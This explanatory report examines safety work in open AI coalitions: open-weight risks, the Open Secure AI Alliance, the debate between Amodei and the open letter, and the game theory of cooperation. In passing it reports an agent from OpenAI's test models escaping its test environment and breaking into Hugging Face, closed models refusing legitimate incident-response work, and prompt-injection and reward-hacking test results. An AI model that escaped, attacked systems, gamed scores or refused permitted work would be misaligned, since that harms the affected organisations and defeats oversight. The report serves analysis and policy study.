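# Safety work in open AI coalitions: what developers can coordinate and how to judge it

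## Open AI coalitions and what they promise on safety

An open AI coalition is a standing group of organisations, mostly companies, that build or use AI models that anyone can download, and that work under a common name towards stated aims. The best known are the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023, and two coalitions that the chip maker NVIDIA started in 2026. NVIDIA set up the Nemotron Coalition in March to build models with partner laboratories. It launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July and passed it about five weeks later to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Many of the coalitions' members compete with each other for customers.

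All three coalitions favour faster progress in open AI, and two also name safety as an aim. Their public promises are voluntary commitments, meaning that no law requires members to make them. What such promises can achieve depends first on a technical fact about the models.

### What changes once anyone can download a model

The AI models discussed here consist of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers but, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out, not necessarily the full training code or the data. An open-weight model is therefore less open than ordinary open-source software, whose instructions anyone can read. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, study it and train it further. A closed model stays on its developer's computers.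 Users send requests to a service, and the developer can record or refuse those requests, change the model at any time or cut off a customer's access. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) describes open weights as cheaper and more flexible, but harder to control after release.

A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. Many coalition documents use "guardrails" for safeguards that block a request or an action. Suppose someone asks a closed model for help with malicious software. The developer may have taught the model to refuse such requests through post-training, which is further training that changes the behaviour of a finished base model. If the model doesn't refuse, a filter on the service may block the answer. If the filter also fails, staff may notice the pattern and close the account, and the developer can then fix the weakness for every user at once.

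If the same person has downloaded the weights, the trained refusal is the only one of these safeguards that still applies, because the filter and the monitoring run on the developer's servers. The refusal is stored in the weights, so further training can alter it. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody can make people who have the old one delete it.

Much of the safety work on an open-weight model has to happen before release, and the people who host the model have to do the rest. When the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of model hazards in December 2026, its co-founder Zico Kolter said that a firm running an open-weight model itself wants to know that the model behaves reasonably by default. The early results were poor for open models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan tested models against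 prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon failed within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

That gap does not isolate the effect of openness, since the two models come from different companies and were trained differently. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model, also had a rate of 62.8% on a separate test for reward hacking, which means using tricks to earn a good score without doing the task. The results do support Kolter's practical worry that a host who downloads a weak model also gets its weaknesses, without the developer's service to catch some of them.

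Much of the newer work concerns agents. An agent is a model that can use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. The software that connects the model to its tools is called the harness. In a coding agent, for example, the model proposes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. Because every action passes through the harness, it can also record actions, block them or require a person's approval.

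*AI security has to be built in the open*, on the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model to trusted hardware. The harness only requests an action. A separate enforcement layer, at the system the action would affect, allows, narrows or blocks it. A containment layer can isolate the agent, revoke its access and undo what it did. These controls work with both open and closed models, but only if someone chooses to install them.

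Coalition documents tend not to distinguish safety from security. Safety means preventing harm from a model's use or behaviour, as when a model declines to help design a pathogen. Security means protecting systems against attack, for example by digitally signing software updates. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is a problem for both, and this overlap is one reason the terms get confused.

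### Three coalitions and their promises

The AI Alliance began with more than 50 founding members and collaborators. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* lists among them the chip makers AMD and Intel, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and universities such as Harvard, Imperial College London and the University of Tokyo. The founders wanted to develop evaluation standards for AI systems, compile a list of vetted safety tools, spread AI skills and inform public debate.

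The AI Alliance later set out principles that make everyone who develops, deploys or uses models responsible for safety and security. It says that, where possible, developers should let outsiders scrutinise models, datasets and benchmarks, and should support community tools that reduce risk and help prevent misuse. It also asks governments not to place disproportionate regulatory burdens on open innovation. These principles are very general. A member could cite "where possible" to excuse nearly any omission, and sharing responsibility across the whole supply chain makes it hard to hold any one party accountable when something goes wrong.

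The AI Alliance now works through two non-profit bodies. The AI Alliance Community does research and education, including open work on data, evaluation and safety. The AI Alliance Association is an industry association that builds open models, agents and applications and represents its members to governments. The safety research is therefore separate from the advocacy, at least on paper.

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly sell access to closed models, formed the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Its aims are similar to the AI Alliance's, with a focus on safeguards for models more advanced than any then available. The Coalition for Secure AI, which noze's *Open Secure AI Alliance* dates to July 2024, writes practical security guidance under the standards body OASIS Open. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security*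 (2026) lists sponsors from both the open and closed camps, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA.

The Nemotron Coalition is different because its members came together to make a product. NVIDIA (2026) announced it on 16 March with eight partners: Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral AI, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab. Their first project was a base model from Mistral and NVIDIA that would be the basis for NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 family. The other members would contribute data, evaluations and expertise.

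The Nemotron Coalition's announcement barely mentions safety. Misha Laskin of Reflection AI speaks of building "frontier open and safe models", and Harrison Chase of LangChain promises rigorous evaluation of capabilities and a clear view of what agents do. NVIDIA does not commit the group to any safety test, shared safeguard or condition for release. The coalition made hardly any safety promises, so it would be unfair to accuse it of breaking them. It matters here because it is the coalition that produces a model, and several of its members also belong to the alliance that talks most about safety.

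The Open Secure AI Alliance has 37 founders, ranging from security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks to businesses that mainly use AI, such as Capital One and DoorDash (Raj, *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*). By early August the list had passed 120 names, including Amazon, Intel, Mistral, SAP and Samsung Electronics. The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, The Stack reported. The Foundation had been a partner from the start, and Virtualization Review (2026) described its role as providing neutral ground for competitors to work on shared infrastructure.

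The growth shows how widely the industry wants to support open models, but it is weak evidence about safety work. NVIDIA's launch announcement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, sets no duties for members, so a member may contribute a team of engineers or nothing beyond goodwill.

NVIDIA writes in the announcement that openness should go together with strong safeguards, clear rules against malicious misuse, rigorous evaluation and rapid repair. It says the alliance will find, fix and disclose vulnerabilities using open technologies, and that its mission is to give defenders everywhere advanced open tools "they can trust and control". On the website, the members add that they will test systems together, share evidence and turn discoveries into protections for everyone.

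The AI Alliance and the Open Secure AI Alliance give much the same account of how safety relates to progress. The AI Alliance's mission joins "advancing core capabilities" to trusted frameworks for safety and security in a single sentence. NVIDIA expects open, secure systems to strengthen defenders, competition and technological leadership at once. In both accounts, publishing a model lets more people build on it and find its faults, so members never have to trade progress against safety. Neither the AI Alliance's principles nor NVIDIA's two announcements specify a capability level at which a member should hold a model back.

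### The case that defenders need open models

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July 2026, is the fullest statement of the case. It came three days before the Open Secure AI Alliance. The first version, preserved as NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August, and a later August version has about 270. Google and OpenAI signed, although both mostly sell closed models.

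Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let a small firm or a university use advanced AI without training a model from scratch, keep prices down through competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because released weights leave the developer's control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

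The signatories respond that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable capability. They also argue that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe. Someone can breach or misuse closed models, the models can fail in ways that outsiders never see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open models, they argue, let many teams examine behaviour, find weaknesses and develop safeguards, much as open-source programmers have done for ordinary software.

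Open AI models resemble open-source software in some ways, but their flaws are harder to find and correct. When a volunteer finds a flaw in an open-source program, she can usually point to the faulty lines, and users who want protection install the corrected version. Nobody can find a dangerous ability just by reading a model's weights, so testers have to probe for it, and they may miss it. A correction also reaches only the users who want it. Users have every reason to update when a flaw endangers them, but if the flaw is that the model will help them harm others, those who intend such harm will decline the update.

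The alliance's founding argument rests on a real incident. In July 2026 an autonomous agent system, which OpenAI later traced to its own models under test, broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff tried to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first gave the material to leading closed models through commercial services. The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards, which could not tell an investigator from an attacker, blocked them. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

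Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The staff used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They report finishing in hours work that would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in the log left the company's systems.

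This is good evidence that an organisation under attack may need a capable model that no outside provider can block it from using, and that it should have one ready before the attack starts. Hugging Face draws the same lesson, but adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it sent its complaint to the providers. They could presumably reduce such refusals by verifying investigators in advance, although the victim would still have to send sensitive logs to an outside provider.

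The coalition's supporters strengthened the claim as they retold it. Hugging Face credits GLM 5.2 with the analysis. It lists the steps that ended the intrusion separately (closing the vulnerable code paths, rebuilding machines, replacing credentials) and does not attribute them to the model. NVIDIA writes that Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to analyse the actions "and contain the intrusion". The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) states that the defenders could analyse the attack and remedy it "only because of their access to open models". Hugging Face's account does not support the word "only". One successful investigation with a model that was already public also does not settle whether releasing a much more capable one would help defenders more than attackers.

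### The objection, and how far the reply meets it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputed that point. Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that declined to sign the letter, and it published his reasons on 27 July. He accepts much of what the signatories say about access, competition and customer control, and he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He is concerned about powerful models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack. He argues that when such a model's weights are open, it is very difficult to apply guardrails or monitor its use, and nobody can withdraw it after release.

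He then challenges the letter's assumptions that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He gives an example from biology, where a sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone turn a dangerous virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while getting a vaccine or treatment to the whole population takes years even in the best case.

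The example matters to the argument because it shows that the balance between attack and defence can differ between fields. In computer security, a defender with a strong model can find and fix a hole before anyone uses it, sometimes within hours, but no similar repair exists for the human immune system. A coalition that proves its case in cybersecurity has therefore not proved it for biology, and the Hugging Face episode involved only cybersecurity.

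In its launch announcement, NVIDIA acknowledges that people can misuse open models and remove their guardrails. It argues that closed systems do not eliminate these risks, that secrecy will not stop determined attackers from seeking or exploiting powerful AI, and that safety depends on the whole agent system, including permissions, logs and evaluation, rather than on whether the weights are open.

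Some of this is persuasive. The models that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a closed developer and escaped from its test environment, so closed weights do not guarantee control. But according to Forlini, OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype involved and cut off its own researchers' access to it. If the weights had been public, those steps would not have affected anyone else's copies. NVIDIA's answer that the risks "are not unique to open systems" is true of misuse in general but does not address the problem of recalling released weights. It is also hard to reconcile with the letter NVIDIA had signed three days earlier, which calls the risks of open weights "distinct".

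The argument about the whole agent system has a similar gap. A bank that deploys an open-weight model can add permissions, logs and an enforcement layer, and shared tools will help it do that well. A criminal who downloads the same model will leave the enforcement layer out. Coalition tools are therefore valuable for protecting willing users from accidents and outside attacks, but they do little to stop a user who intends harm.

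Both sides have money at stake, but that doesn't settle whether Amodei is right about viruses. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* shows a fairly clear pattern in which companies that sell chips gain from every additional model, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn their revenue by selling access to models that only they hold. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* noted that the success of NVIDIA's open models would keep its hardware and software at the centre of the market. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who warned that scrutiny of open models could turn into regulatory capture, meaning rules that entrench the largest companies in the name of safety. Financial interests don't fully predict a company's position, since OpenAI signed the letter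 within days of the report that placed it in the opposing camp.

Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree less in practice than their quarrel suggests. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with less capable ones exempt. He does not want to ban open-weight models. He thinks tests might show that their risk is manageable, and he mentions research into training methods that could make them safer. The signatories also want rigorous evaluation, but with protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

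The central question is whether someone must demonstrate harm before a protection applies. Waiting for evidence is often tolerable with a closed model, because the developer can still act on it. Once weights are released, the evidence may come too late for anyone to use. An open coalition therefore has a stronger reason than a closed laboratory to test before release, and members can accept that reason without sharing Amodei's pessimism about the balance between attack and defence.

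### A policy appeal and a cybersecurity programme

Both documents came out while American officials were debating what to do about Chinese open-weight models, and some had reportedly considered barring US companies from using them. Willison read the letter as an attempt to keep the government from imposing limits in the name of safety. NVIDIA addresses a section of the alliance's launch announcement to policymakers. It asks them to treat open models, harnesses and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities", warns that blanket restrictions on advanced open systems would weaken defence and concentrate power in a few closed providers, and calls for investment in shared datasets, evaluation frameworks and attack simulators. Defense One's *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance* opens by describing companies joining together to press for continued access to open models.

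Such advocacy is legitimate, and a coalition may well be right about the policy it asks for, but it shapes the incentives of whoever runs the safety work. If an open model contributes to a serious incident, the facts that would help other members protect themselves could also help opponents argue for restrictions. The AI Alliance has at least put its advocacy and its safety research into separate legal bodies. The Open Secure AI Alliance uses a single page to invite members both to contribute tools and to help shape guidance for regulators.

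In the headline of its announcement, NVIDIA promises that the alliance will address both "AI Safety and Security", but the contributions it names are heavily weighted toward one of the two.

| Contributor | Contribution | What it does | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | NOOA, a research framework for harnesses | Makes an agent's behaviour easier to test, trace and audit | Safety and security |
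| HPE | Work on SPIFFE/SPIRE, an identity standard | Lets systems verify which agents and services they are dealing with | Security |
| Hugging Face | Safetensors, a file format for weights | Prevents a model file from running hidden code | Security |
| IBM and Red Hat | Lightwell | Supplies digitally signed patches for open-source software | Security |
| Microsoft | MDASH, a harness for several agents | Finds software bugs and proves that attackers could exploit them | Security |
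| SpaceXAI | Grok Build, a coding agent, with a plan to publish the Grok weights | Gives developers an open agent and, later, open models | Openness and capability |

Four of the six are useful, conventional security tools. NOOA comes closest to addressing the wider safety of models, because a developer who can trace an agent's actions is more likely to notice when it has done something it should not have. None of the six addresses biological misuse, deception by models, or how to build safeguards that survive when someone retrains the model, a problem particular to open weights. SpaceXAI's plan to publish more weights would release capability, though the announcement presents it as a contribution to defence. Several of the items also appear to be work the companies were already doing. Hugging Face, for instance, had offered Safetensors to another body, the PyTorch Foundation.

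The alliance has also since released a draft of SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, for comment. SAFE is a scheme for confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, which it developed with Microsoft and other alliance partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reported that it combines shared definitions of risk, tests, and post-training to correct weaknesses found in testing. According to Tom's Hardware, its subjects include harmful behaviour, sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear), and the security of the code that models write.

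## Choosing which safety work to share

Companies have to disclose much more to take part in SAFE than to use Model Risk Bench. Model Risk Bench is on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, so any developer can download it and run the tests without revealing anything. A company that reports to SAFE has to describe how one of its own systems went wrong. A coalition that treats these as the same kind of work will probably end up with many shared tests but few candid reports.

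Tech.eu reports that a questioner at a conference in Prague suggested to Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, that coalition members might not want to share information with rivals. Weatherford pointed to how many companies had joined, but acknowledged that somebody will always ask "is this the best thing for my company". The answer differs from one piece of safety work to another, and a coalition can work out much of it before anyone commits money.

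### Four questions for each job

Jobs are easier to judge when they are described narrowly enough that someone could deliver them. "Work on cyber misuse" is too broad, while "a public set of requests for testing whether a model will write malicious software" is about right. The organisers can then ask four questions about each job.

1. **Does each member gain even if its rivals gain too?** A repair to a software library that every member uses passes easily. A training method that makes one company's model better than the others does not. If the answer is no, goodwill won't sustain the work, and members will need a payment or a penalty.
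2. **Can members do the work without trade secrets?** Training data, unreleased models and customers' records are the usual obstacles. Often the members can divide the job, so that they share a format or a method and keep the sensitive material at home.
3. **Can others check it?** Anyone can rerun a published test, but an incident that a company has kept quiet is invisible from outside. Where checking is hard, the coalition needs an independent inspector before anyone relies on the result.
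4. **Does it still help if some developers stay out?** Tech.eu found Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI missing from the Open Secure AI Alliance's membership. NVIDIA's list of partners also lacks Z.ai, whose model Hugging Face used in its investigation. If the work fails without such companies, the coalition should seek a wider agreement or a law, and shouldn't present its own promise as protection.

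Secrecy and checking are mostly design problems, which a coalition can reduce with effort. Rivalry and outsiders are more serious problems, because redesigning a report form won't change how much a competitor earns by ignoring it.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, did a similar exercise for states such as the United States and China. They considered four risks of cooperating: the work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, it could help a rival catch up, it could expose sensitive information, and a partner could use its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judged that written protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI systems are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations.

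Bucknall and colleagues rank evaluations low, despite the success of shared test suites, because they have tests of dangerous capability in mind. To find out the worst a model can do, testers use techniques that draw out its best performance, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its product. Anyone who wants a model to have a dangerous ability could also use the test scores to track their progress. Tests for false or biased content carry little of this risk. A coalition should therefore handle ordinary tests separately from tests of dangerous capability.

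### Why a useful test may go unbuilt

Suppose five firms would all benefit from the same test suite, which costs 10 to build and is worth 6 to each of them. The total value of 30 is three times the cost, but a firm that builds the suite alone loses 4, so no firm does. If all five share the cost equally, each pays 2 and comes out 4 ahead.

Agreeing to split the cost of the suite five ways is harder than it looks, because the suite is most useful when it is public, and a firm can use a public suite without having paid for it.

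| Firms that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each firm that doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | no such firm |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | −4 | 6 |

A firm that expects the other four to pay does better by keeping its money, because it then gains 6 instead of 4. This is free-riding, which means benefiting from joint work without contributing to it. Two payers are enough to make the project worthwhile, so every firm would like to be one of the three that wait, but if four wait, nobody builds anything.

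The firms could agree to go ahead only if all five pay, which would make each payment decisive. But the threat to cancel is not very credible, because if one firm refuses, the other four still gain 3.5 each by building the suite, and the firm that refused knows this.

Economists call such a suite a public good. Paul Samuelson gave the theory of public goods its mathematical form in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), which describes "collective consumption goods" that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. The usual definition adds a second condition, that nobody can keep others from using the good. A published test meets both conditions, but the engineers' time needed to write it does not, because a week spent on the test can't also be spent on a product.

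*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI companies. Everyone benefits from safety work, but the company that does it bears the cost, so companies left to themselves will do too little. The paper also describes club goods, such as academic journals, which many people can use at once but whose owner can shut people out. A coalition could make its test suite a club good by giving it only to firms that pay. That would stop the free-riding, but outsiders could no longer rerun the tests, and developers outside the coalition would be no safer. It may be better to publish the suite and reserve a smaller benefit for those who pay, such as a vote on what the next version covers.

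Some firms will pay even when they know others will not. If one of the five sells chips, the suite might be worth 15 to it (another invented figure), because customers who trust open models buy more hardware. That firm could pay the entire 10 and still gain 5, while the other four would get the suite for nothing. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" when some members gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues apply his idea to powerful states, but it also fits a chip maker.

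Companies that sell cloud computing or security services are in much the same position. A cloud company earns money when customers run an open-weight model on its machines, whoever trained the model, and a security company earns money by protecting the agents built on it. The Open Secure AI Alliance comes close to saying so on its website, which states that capable open models extend rivalry beyond model developers to "chips, applications, and services". Model Risk Bench fits this pattern, since NVIDIA and Microsoft wrote its risk taxonomy (an agreed list of kinds of harm, with definitions), and Infosecurity Magazine names Cisco, which sells network and security equipment, among the other contributors. This doesn't prove that sales were the motive, but it means the work needn't depend on altruism.

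Relying on such firms has a drawback. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that when reliability depends on everyone's combined effort, the party with the highest benefit relative to its cost does all the work, and stops too early because it weighs only its own benefit. In a coalition, the funder's interests are likely to affect what gets built, too. A chip seller has good reason to fund tests that reassure customers, but much less reason to fund one that might show a popular open model should not have been released.

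### Why firms release when they would rather wait

A joint delay is a different problem. Suppose two firms each have a powerful open-weight model that would benefit from more testing. With invented numbers again, each firm gets 3 if both delay. If only one releases, it gets 5 from reaching the market first, and the other loses 2. If both release, each gets 0.

| One firm's choice | Its payoff if the other delays | Its payoff if the other releases |
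|---|---|---|
| Delay | 3 | −2 |
| Release | 5 | 0 |

A firm gets 2 more by releasing than by delaying, whatever the other firm does. Both firms therefore release and get 0, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by waiting. The same reasoning holds for any number of firms, as long as an early releaser still does better than a firm left waiting, and each extra firm is one more that can spoil the delay.

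*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses a table of this kind to analyse how competition can push AI companies to spend too little on safety. It identifies five factors that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a larger gain when everyone does, a smaller loss for a firm that cooperates when others don't, a smaller reward for exploiting others, and a worse outcome when nobody cooperates.

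Their method shows that trust alone isn't enough to make delaying the better choice. Let *p* be the probability that the other firm delays. Delaying is then worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2 on average, and releasing is worth 5*p*. Releasing is always worth 2 more, so a firm does better by releasing even if it is certain that its rival will delay.

The payoffs have to change before efforts to build trust can matter. If customers avoided hastily released models, so that a lone releaser earned 2 instead of 5, delaying would be the better choice whenever *p* was above two-thirds. A penalty of 3 on every early release would make delaying the better choice even for a firm with no trust.

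Askell and colleagues warn that modeling cooperation as a single round makes its prospects look worse than they are. Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so a firm may keep an agreement now because it wants others to keep it next year. But the paper notes that a company may be unable to tell whether a rival is complying, since "adequate testing" has no sharp boundary. Retaliation also comes too late to undo an early release of open weights.

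### The best contribution and the weakest member

In the test-suite example the firms have to raise enough money, and it hardly matters where it comes from, whereas in the release example a single firm can undo the work of all the others. *From weakest-link to best-shot*, by the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), is the standard account of this difference. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer added two cases, a best-shot rule under which only the largest contribution counts and a weakest-link rule under which the smallest sets the level for all.

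Varian explains the three cases with a city's defences. In the first, the strength of a wall depends on the total work of its builders. In the second, attackers can climb over at the lowest point, so the city's safety depends on the laziest builder. In the third, there are several walls and only the highest matters, so one good builder is enough.

A safety test is close to best-shot, because one good test that everybody can use is more useful than ten mediocre tests of the same risk. Incident reports add up, since each can reveal a failure that the others missed. Containing a dangerous capability is a weakest-link problem, because if nine developers hold back models that could help design a pathogen and a tenth publishes one, anyone can download it.

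Hirshleifer's main result was that the underproduction of a public good is worst in best-shot cases and considerably milder in weakest-link cases. This seems at first to contradict the idea that tests are the easy part. In a best-shot case one contribution is enough, so everyone can wait for someone else to make it. A party that slacks in a weakest-link case lowers the level for itself too, because the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed these predictions in experiments where players contributed one after another.

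These findings apply when everyone loses if the level falls. A firm that breaks a joint delay gets a payoff of 5, whereas a member of a chain gang gets nothing for letting the chain break. Containing dangerous capability is therefore a weakest-link problem that rewards the weakest link, so Hirshleifer's reason for optimism no longer holds.

Varian shows that when parties have different costs, the one with the highest cost determines the reliability of a weakest-link system, so reliability tends to fall as more parties join. The more companies there are that can train a dangerous model, the more likely it is that one of them sees little point in holding back. A chip seller with enough money can get a best-shot job done alone, but in a weakest-link job, one developer's care can't make up for another's release.

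A coalition can do some weakest-link jobs because its members want the result. If members' products depend on each other's software, one company with careless update procedures exposes them all. Varian finds that when parties act in turn and can see earlier choices, they settle on the highest level of effort that the least motivated party would accept. A large member that publicly adopts a strict procedure first may therefore lead the others to adopt it too.

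### Six jobs in order

The table applies the four questions to the main jobs that open coalitions have taken on or discussed. The ratings are judgements, and a coalition with different members might place a job a row higher or lower.

| Rank and job | Do members gain if rivals gain too? | Possible without trade secrets? | Can others check it? | Useful if some developers stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
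| 1. Definitions and tests | Yes | Mostly; tests of dangerous capability are an exception | Yes, by rerunning them | Yes |
| 2. Vulnerability repair | Yes, in software they all use | Mostly, with a short period of secrecy | Yes, by examining the patch | Yes, for everyone who installs it |
| 3. Safeguards | Mostly | Partly | Partly, by attacking them | Partly; they protect willing users |
| 4. Incident reports | Partly; the reporter bears the cost | Partly | Hardly; silence looks like safety | Yes |
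| 5. Release thresholds | Only if rivals also comply | Partly | Partly | Little |
| 6. Pace of development | No, unless nearly all comply | No | Hardly | Little |

Vulnerability repair comes second mainly because a patch helps only those who install it. Its advantage is that institutions already exist to do it. NVIDIA says the alliance will build on the Akrites initiative and the OpenSSF community's work, both connected with the Linux Foundation. These efforts repair the software around a model, not its weights.

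Safeguards are difficult to share when they also make a model more attractive to customers. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that also improves performance. People rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. A company that has found a better version of the technique may reasonably regard it as a competitive advantage. A coalition could start with controls in the harness, such as a tool that logs an agent's actions, because they raise fewer problems of this kind.

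Incident reporting would rank higher if usefulness were the only criterion. According to Bucknall and colleagues, existing public databases draw on news articles, so they miss failures that never reached the press, which may be crucial for estimating risk. Each company has good reason not to report its own incidents, even though it would like to read its competitors' reports. *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* (Kerravala, 2026) describes how the alliance introduced SAFE at the Black Hat security conference, only days after the alliance launched. The early start is welcome, but a common form does not remove the reason for silence. Agreeing on what counts as an incident is a sensible part to separate out first, because no company has to disclose its own failures to do it.

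Setting and publishing a release threshold is also easier than keeping to it. Bucknall and colleagues include setting thresholds among the protocols that even rival states could discuss, because the parties mostly write down what they already know. Keeping to a threshold when a competitor is about to release is the problem in the payoff table above.

Pace comes last because it does badly on every question. Members would have to reveal how much they plan to train and when, and competition law limits what rivals may agree about these plans. Members also couldn't easily check each other's claims. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues wrote that methods for verifying how companies use their computing hardware were still at an early stage.

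### Whether easy work displaces hard work

A coalition that follows this ranking will begin with tests and patches, and it may never get further. Staff who maintain a test suite have less time to negotiate a release threshold. The easy work also gives members a reputation for safety, which may reduce the pressure on them to do more.

It may reduce pressure from governments as well. Askell and colleagues note that industries sometimes regulate themselves to pre-empt state regulation. In the remarks Tech.eu reported, Weatherford traced the alliance's origins to discussions in Washington about new AI laws and said NVIDIA wanted "to get ahead of the conversation". He may have meant only that companies should offer their expertise early. Still, a coalition with this origin has a reason to prefer work that looks good quickly.

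Safety work that is hard to coordinate depends on work that is easier to share. For example, companies can't agree to hold back models above some level of danger until they have a common way to measure it. Askell and colleagues argue that joint research also lets companies learn what the others are working on. They also argue that openness works best when companies increase it step by step, because they are then less tempted to break the agreement at each stage.

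If the delay in the release example is divided into ten stages, each with a tenth of the original payoffs, a firm that breaks the agreement at the first stage gets 0.5 instead of 0.3. But if the other firm then stops cooperating, the first loses 0.3 at each of the nine remaining stages, or 2.7 in all, for a gain of 0.2. Small steps therefore help, provided that each firm can see what the other did and neither knows which stage will be the last. If the firms knew the last stage, one would break the agreement there, its rival would anticipate this and break it a stage earlier, and the same reasoning could end cooperation at every earlier stage.

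The reply is therefore convincing for only some easy projects. A shared test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack lets members define a release threshold and check whether a competitor has crossed it. A shared test for sycophancy is worth having, but it doesn't bring members closer to a joint decision about dangerous models. For each easy project, organisers can identify a harder one that will use its results, and set a date for the harder project before the easy one is finished.

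## Agreeing on risks and running the same tests

NVIDIA and Microsoft wrote the Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy for Model Risk Bench. The taxonomy was released on 1 December 2026. On the same day, Artificial Analysis, a company that measures and ranks AI models, launched its Safety Index, which uses part of the taxonomy to compare open-weight and closed models.

Developers already test their own models, but their results are hard to compare. If one developer reports that its model refused 95% of harmful requests and another reports 90%, the first may have used easier requests or counted a partial answer as a refusal. A coalition can remove such differences only if its members agree on the harms, the requests, the test conditions and the scoring rule, because each of these can change which model scores higher.

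### Defining the harms

A good definition lets two testers read the same answer and agree on whether it is harmful. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's list of AI risks, where each entry explains a risk and why it matters, and points to related entries in other lists. The entry for hallucination, meaning a model's false statements, points to "confabulation" in a framework from NIST, the American standards agency, and to "overreliance" in a list from OWASP, a software security group. Two teams that start from these related entries could count different events, because confabulation is something a model does, while overreliance is a mistake by the person who believes it.

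Lists also differ in how they sort risks. IBM's uses four categories, mostly based on where a risk arises: in the model's input, while the model is working, in its output, or outside the technology. The Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy groups risks by subject into five areas. The table gives the examples that Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists for each area and shows which of them the first version of the Safety Index covers.

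| Area | Examples of risks | Covered by the first index |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Help with cyberattacks; malicious tool calls; extraction of a model's safety policy | Help with cyberattacks |
| Data protection | Disclosure of personal data; disclosure of training data; theft of the model | None |
| Content | Self-harm; child safety; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; non-consensual sexual imagery | All except sexual imagery |
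| Human–AI interaction | Deception; designs that manipulate users; sycophancy | None |
| Bias | Profiling by AI; marginalisation | None |

The index therefore starts with four of the fifteen examples. Artificial Analysis says it chose harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias and manipulation because the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because so much depends on context.

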